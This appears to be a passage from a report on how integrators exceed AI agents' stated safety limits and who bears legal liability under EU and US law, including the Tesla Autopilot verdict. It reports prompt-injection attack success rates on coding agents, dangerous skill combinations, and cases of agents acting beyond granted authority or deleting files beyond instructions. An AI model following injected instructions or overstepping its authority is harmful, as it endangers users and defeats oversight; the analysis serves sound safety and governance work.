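An agent with both abilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ can reach *f*, but an agent with only one of them can't. Checking components separately therefore can't guarantee that the assembled system is safe. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs with several tools included a step that needed two or more abilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, as when an agent needs both a flight and a hotel before it can issue an itinerary.

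In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous pairs among real add-ons for coding agents. They formed 211,575 pairs from add-ons that had each passed inspection, and a scanner flagged 22% of the pairs. Human reviewers judged only about 18% of a sample of the flagged dangers to be real, which suggests that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. Whether anything happened then depended on the model. Given the same request to download and run a suspicious program, one model did so in most trials and another refused. Installing the add-ons didn't make models more willing to carry out such requests, but it determined what they could do.

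Practitioners have simpler rules for finding the worst combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists similar properties, but its third also covers changing things, such as moving money. Under Meta's rule, an agent with all three properties in one session needs human approval or another reliable check. The refund agent already has all three, since it reads strangers' messages, sees order data and pays out money. If a shop removes the approval step, only the payment tool's checks can justify letting the agent run under this rule, and the database credential weakens one of those checks.

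There is also some direct evidence that open networks and missing checks make each other worse. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with instructions hidden in outside content. Anthropic reports that 5.83% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when an automated reviewer checked its actions, and 19.03% succeeded when it had full access. For Anthropic's newest models, the rates were zero with the automated check and 0.09% on average without it. The attackers had prepared their attacks against an older Anthropic model, so comparing companies is less informative than comparing settings.

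### What the integrator can do

An integrator that knows it has exceeded a limit can reduce the agent's authority while it gathers new evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that does this automatically. The software accepts evidence only if it is both valid and applicable. For instance, the trial of the shop's staff remains valid after the shop removes the approval step, but it no longer applies.

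Evidence can also stop applying when nobody has changed the agent. In Shajari's example, a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and then prices start to swing wildly. Shajari's software responds by lowering the agent's trading limits, requiring human approval or restricting it to recommendations. It also rejects any order the agent had permission to place before the change but hasn't yet carried out. The refund agent needs the same protection, or refunds it queued under the old rules could go out after the shop has tightened them. Shajari tested the software only with a simulated broker.

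Gathering new evidence can take far more work than the original tests did. Suppose the shop wants to keep memory on, and the agent's notes build up over 100 conversations before the harness deletes them. Those conversations are no longer independent, so the shop has to count each run of 100 as a single history. Testing 30,000 conversations, as before, now covers only 300 histories. If none of them goes wrong, the shop can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 history in 100 does, whereas the old claim was fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000.

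The shop could instead add a safeguard, such as a filter that checks refunds before payment. If the filter misses 10% of wrong refunds and staff miss 20%, the shop can multiply those rates to get a combined miss rate of 2% only if the mistakes are independent. Srivastava points out that the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on whether staff miss the same refunds as the filter.

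### What the provider can do

If a provider learns that many shops have switched memory on, it can test the agent with memory and publish a second claim, probably a weaker one. It can also state that its original claim doesn't cover those shops, and if it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it may have to update its Model Report. But withdrawing a claim doesn't change any shop's settings, so the agent keeps running with memory on, and shops that never read the manual won't notice that the provider has removed part of it.

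Changing the software works better when the provider also supplies the harness. When its automated check is on, Claude Code suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because commands allowed by such a rule would skip the check. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### When nobody notices

An integrator may exceed a limit for months without harm, so nothing prompts anyone to reassess. Those months are not evidence for or against the provider's claim, but a manager is likely to take them as proof that the limit was unnecessary.

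Small changes are particularly easy to miss. If the shop raises its 50-euro approval threshold by 10% every month, the threshold reaches 157 euros after a year, although no single increase seems large enough to justify a retest. Srivastava's method doesn't model this accumulation and leaves companies to set their own limit on it.

A safeguard can also remain formally in place after it has stopped working. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure between people and agents. In 44 of them, authority that a user had granted for one purpose spread to other activities. In one case, an agent took over an engineer's role in a process that required a second person to agree. The engineer still counted as the second person but no longer made the decision. Because all 695 cases are failures, they don't show how common the problem is among agents overall. *Are You Still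 the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) studies permissions that persist after an agent changes. It describes the problem formally and also leaves measuring its frequency to later work.

### Who can detect a breach

A provider that hosts the model sees a lot of text but not the system around the model. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. It also can't see whether a person reviews an action afterwards, or tell whether a financial trade is real or simulated. The provider and the shop would therefore notice different changes to the refund agent.

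| Change | What the provider can see | What the shop can see |
|---|---|---|
| Approval removed | The same refund request as before | The setting, and supervisors with nothing to approve |
| Credential added | Perhaps a new tool, but not everything the credential allows | The credential's permissions, if somebody looks them up |
| Network opened | A browsing tool and the pages the agent reads | The network settings and traffic |
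| Memory switched on | Notes in the text that the harness sends to the model | The stored notes |
| Run of a week | Many requests that it can't reliably join together | Start and stop times in the harness's log |

The provider can't see that an approval step is missing, although that could matter more than a new tool. The shop could see nearly everything in the table, but many companies don't check. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports a software vendor's finding that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. In the survey that Zorz covers, 49% could audit every action their agents took.

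Some products also make it hard to check or correct an agent's permissions. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) notes that outsiders can't always inspect the settings of an agent that another company hosts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude Cowork users could not revoke access to a folder, and users of ChatGPT's agent mode could not set any permission policy for the remote browser that the agent controls.

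Integrators have better tools when they run the harness themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a company can export a log of every permission decision and mode change, and users can't override centrally managed policies. The company could use the log to trigger an alert whenever someone turns approvals off.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, suggest keeping a machine-readable record of each agent's authority, including its tools, credentials, memory and approval steps. They made 33 changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, such as removing an approval step or making memory persistent, and their software identified every one. A provider could publish the record of the configuration it tested, and the shop's software could compare it with the shop's own record each night. But the comparison covers only what somebody has recorded. PocketOS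 didn't know its agent could reach an account-wide token, so the token would not have been in the record.

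## Whether a stated limit moves legal responsibility to the integrator

Comparing the shop's record with the provider's can show that the shop exceeded a limit, but it doesn't settle who has to pay if the agent then harms somebody. The two companies can divide the loss by contract, but the contract doesn't bind an injured customer or passer-by who never signed it. Their claims depend largely on product law, which has long covered cases where manufacturers told buyers not to do something and many did it anyway.

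### Foreseeable misuse in product safety law

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not intended in the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a factory worker may take the guard off a metal press because the guard slows the work. The manufacturer knows people do this, so it can't design the press only for workers who follow the manual.

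The Directive also sets the order in which a manufacturer must deal with a hazard:

1. Design it out, for instance by building a press that can't close on a hand.
2. Guard against whatever danger remains, with a switch that stops the press when someone opens the guard.
3. Warn users about the danger that is left.

A manufacturer may not skip straight to the warning just because it is the cheapest option. A provider that supplies the refund agent's harness could follow the same order. It could first build a payment tool that cannot pay out more than 200 euros, then require a check on refunds above 50 euros, and finally describe in the manual the kinds of fraud that may still get through. A limit that appears only in the manual is a warning, which is the third step, even if the provider calls it a condition of its safety claim.

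### Articles 3 and 9 of the AI Act

The AI Act adopts both ideas. Its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to other systems is important for agents because they may exceed their purpose at the request of another company's agent.

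On these definitions, a limit that a provider states for its AI system is part of the intended purpose. An integrator that exceeds the limit misuses the system, and the legal question is whether the provider should have expected it. The intended purpose also covers what the provider says in its advertising, so a provider that caps runs at 20 minutes in the manual but advertises an agent that works all weekend has undermined its own limit.

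Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. High-risk systems include those for recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and then inform the companies that use the system. It must also consider how much technical knowledge those companies can be expected to have, so it can't assume that every small firm employs a security engineer. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation.

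Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to systems with a stated purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) points out that intended purpose comes from product safety law and fits awkwardly with AI that has no single purpose. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the definition of misuse leaves open whose intention counts. Article 3 names the provider, but both the company that develops the model and the company that sells an agent built on it can be providers under the Act.

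If an integrator builds a recruitment agent, Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to the integrator, not to the model's provider. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a customer-service agent that processes refunds isn't high-risk unless it contributes to decisions about matters such as credit or insurance. If it isn't high-risk, the main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI.

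Outside the systemic risks that the Code of Practice covers, the Act doesn't require a model's provider to plan for foreseeable misuse, but it does require documentation for companies that build on the model. The European Commission lists what the provider must give them, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and what they need to integrate it. A provider could put its stated limits in this documentation.

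### When an integrator becomes the provider

An integrator that builds an agent and sells it under its own name is that agent's provider from the start. Article 25 deals with companies that take over somebody else's system. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
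- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The first provider then stops being the provider of that particular system under the Act, but it still has to help the new provider. Since the amendments of July 2026, this help has expressly included sharing technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one does not have to help.

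Here the Act does let a company reduce its duties by stating a limit, but the wording is clumsy. If a provider expressly excludes high-risk use, the whole paragraph no longer applies, including the sentence that releases the first provider. Read literally, this would keep a provider responsible for the system if it forbids high-risk use but release it if it doesn't. Since the clause on exclusions goes on to mention only the duty to cooperate, lawmakers probably meant to remove only that duty. The clause also covers only changes that make a system high-risk, so a provider can't use it to avoid duties because a customer switched on memory or removed an approval step.

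CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's usage policy forbids using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a customer's office uses it to screen CVs. The customer may then have changed the system's purpose and unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system. A lawyer quoted in the article calls these provisions a "massive time bomb". Because Microsoft excluded the use, the customer might also have no right under this rule to the documentation it needs to comply.

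Article 25 also requires a company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. An integrator planning a recruitment agent could use this agreement to find out which limits the model's safety claim depends on.

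### Adding tools and retraining a model

An integrator might also become the provider of a model by modifying it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a modified model. The Commission says in its July 2025 guidelines that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and computation serves as a measurable substitute.

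Connecting a model to a browser, a database and permanent memory requires no training, so it adds nothing to this figure. The Commission's explanation doesn't mention tools, but it is reasonable to infer that an integrator can't become the model's provider just by adding them. The Code of Practice supports this reading, since it treats versions with different tools as the same model.

Somewhat oddly, a company could take on a model provider's duties by retraining a model at great expense to write better poetry, but not by giving an unchanged model control of a hospital's servers. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission asks a company that crosses the threshold to document only its own changes and new training data.

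Adding tools can still affect who is responsible for the agent as a system. Under Article 3, a modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements), and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Suppose a hospital buys a high-risk agent that sorts emergency patients by urgency, then connects it to the pharmacy so it can order medicines. The hospital would probably become the agent's provider. The original provider could reduce the uncertainty by assessing likely additions in advance, much as the safety manual for a programmable controller lists permitted combinations.

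CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities in the supply chain. Memory is a further problem because it can change an agent's behaviour without anyone deciding to modify the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

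### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties and fines, but an injured person who wants compensation needs a different law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. It may be hard to say which directive covers a model that a provider releases in November 2026 and keeps updating.

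A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. Under the recitals, which explain the Directive's aims, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider therefore can't defeat a claim just by pointing to a warning in its manual.

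Stated limits may still help a provider whose model is a component of an integrator's agent. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, but has a defence if the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions caused the defect. Suppose a provider rules out using its model with physical machinery, an integrator connects the model to factory robots anyway, and a robot injures a worker. The provider would argue that the integrator's design was at fault, while the worker would argue that the provider should have expected such uses and that the model itself was unsafe.

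If both companies are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. Neither can exclude its liability to the worker by contract. A breach of the AI Act can also help the worker, because courts must presume a defect if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

Many of the losses an agent can cause are outside the Directive. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction of data that isn't used for work. A shop that pays wrong refunds has no claim under it, and PocketOS would have had none for its deleted bookings. A customer whose address leaks would have to rely mainly on data-protection law. Disputes over such losses between a provider and an integrator depend mostly on their contract, where a clearly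 stated limit probably matters much more than it does under the Directive.

### Foreseeable misuse, components and warnings in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and the details vary. Courts commonly ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect, whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, or, as in Florida, both. Under either test, a manufacturer may be liable for harm from uses it did not intend but could foresee, though it doesn't have to make a product that nobody can misuse.

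The component-parts rule limits a supplier's liability for products that others build with its components. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, the supplier is liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration caused the defect. A provider that only rents out access to a model could rely on this rule more easily than one whose engineers help a bank choose its agent's tools and permissions. A provider that sells a finished coding agent could hardly rely on it at all.

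An earlier *Restatement* allowed a seller who had given a warning to assume that people would read and follow it. The 1998 version rejects this and requires a manufacturer to design a danger out if it reasonably can, because a warning would leave too much of the danger in place. The European order of design, guards and warnings is similar, but the Machinery Directive applies before a product goes on sale, while American courts apply their rule after an injury.

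### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

A Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash concerned limits that a manufacturer had stated but not enforced. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped a phone, reached down for it, drove through a stop sign at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

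The facts appear in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida that sent the case to trial. The table compares Tesla's limits with similar limits for AI agents.

| Tesla's limit | How the car enforced it | Similar limit for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads | It didn't. Drivers could switch the feature on on two-lane county roads. | "Staging environment only", when the agent can read a credential for the live system |
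| The driver must pay full attention | The car sensed force on the steering wheel and switched Autopilot off after repeated warnings, but parking briefly restored it | An approval prompt that people can click through |
| No more than 45 miles per hour off the highway | The cruise control kept to the limit until the driver pressed the accelerator | A spending cap that the user can override |

McGee had triggered the switch-off 23 times in three months, including once on the final drive. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of the feature.

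Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. It also cited industry guidance for "Level 2" systems, under which the driver decides when to use each feature. The court held that a jury could still find the design defective, because complying with industry standards is only evidence that a product is safe. Tesla's own expert had admitted that the company could have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, and General Motors already did this with its own system. A crash can have more than one legal cause, so McGee's fault did not rule out Tesla's.

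Messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not what could happen if they didn't, so the court considered them instructions rather than warnings. By the same reasoning, "do not enable persistent memory" in a safety manual is an instruction. A warning would add that one false note could lead the agent to harm many customers.

McGee had never read the owner's manual, which described the dangers. In Florida, not reading a manufacturer's warnings usually defeats a claim that they were inadequate. But the court let the jury consider whether Tesla had made the manual too hard to find by providing it only on the car's touchscreen. A provider that mentions a limit on page 90 of a technical report could face the same argument.

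In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla owed $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages and about $43 million was its share of the compensation. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, as Jenkins reports in *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

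Tesla's appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

The verdict doesn't establish that Tesla would have been liable merely for stating a road limit without enforcing it. The plaintiffs pointed to three missing safeguards: a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla's marketing also worked against its warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons.

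Tesla also made the whole car and controlled its software, which puts it closer to the seller of a finished coding agent than to a provider whose model other companies build into their own products. Its customer was an ordinary driver, not a company with its own duty to check the system. A jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the appeals court may reverse it.

### The case against liability for foreseeable excess

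The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other associations, makes the opposing argument that Florida law doesn't make manufacturers insurers of everyone their products injure. It adds that the three safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected them. Safeguards can also create dangers, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake needlessly and be hit from behind.

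The Chamber's main worry is that companies will leave out safety features because, in its view, the jury punished Tesla for offering one without several others. An AI provider could raise the same objection if a court held that its optional approval step should have been compulsory. But the defence that a safeguard wasn't standard should become harder to use for agents, because Florida courts judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and by late 2026 sandboxes, deny rules and automated checks were all available in widely used coding agents.

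Providers can also say that they can't police every customer, since they can't see many of the breaches. A provider that releases its model for download can't stop a company from removing every safeguard. Making the provider pay for the company's choices wouldn't prevent them and would probably raise prices for everyone, so a shop that checks its refunds carefully would help pay for one that doesn't.

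### The case for liability

Liability does change behaviour where a provider can prevent the harm more cheaply than its customers can. Suppose 2,000 companies use a provider's harness, and each year each has a 1% chance of an accident that costs outsiders €100,000. The expected harm is €2 million a year in total, or €1,000 per company. A software safeguard would prevent it at a yearly cost of €50,000 to a company working alone, or €500,000 to the provider for all of them. (All these figures are invented.)

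If only the integrators are liable, none of them will spend €50,000 to avoid an expected loss of €1,000. If the provider is liable for all the harm, it will spend €500,000 to avoid €2 million in liability. It would still spend that if it were liable for only 33%, Tesla's share of the compensation, because 33% of €2 million is €660,000. The integrators would bear the other 67%, so they would still have some reason to be careful.

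The example assumes that a safeguard in the provider's software would work, which is plausible for a closed network or a cap on payments but much less so for keeping a supervisor attentive. Courts could therefore hold providers responsible for exceeding a stated limit when their software could have blocked the breach, and integrators responsible when the breach depends on how they manage their staff. Foreseeability alone would be a poor test, since providers can foresee nearly everything on the list. Anthropic, for example, has published figures on how often users switch off approval prompts, so it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee them doing so. A rule based only on what providers know might also discourage them from collecting such figures.

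American lawmakers are considering a more direct rule. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Under such a rule, somebody harmed by an agent might not have to show that the developer should have foreseen the integrator's settings. A court would still have to decide whose intention counts. If an integrator tells an agent to clear a shared drive and the agent deletes a stranger's files, the developer never intended the deletion, but the integrator may have.

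### Questions that courts have not decided

No court has yet decided whether a provider should have foreseen that an integrator would remove an approval step, add a credential or let an agent run for a week. Courts also have not decided whether a model accessed over the internet is a component of the integrator's agent, or whether a tendency to exceed instructions makes a model defective. The existing decisions concern simpler products. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida issued a preliminary ruling that allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed.

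Integrators have less reason to expect that they can pass responsibility on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information about fares that its website's chatbot gave a passenger. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger claimed against the airline, and nobody had to identify the software's supplier. Customers of the shop with the refund agent would probably claim against the shop, since they know its name and may never learn who developed the model. The shop would then have to recover the money from the provider, which would first ask whether the shop had kept to the stated limits.
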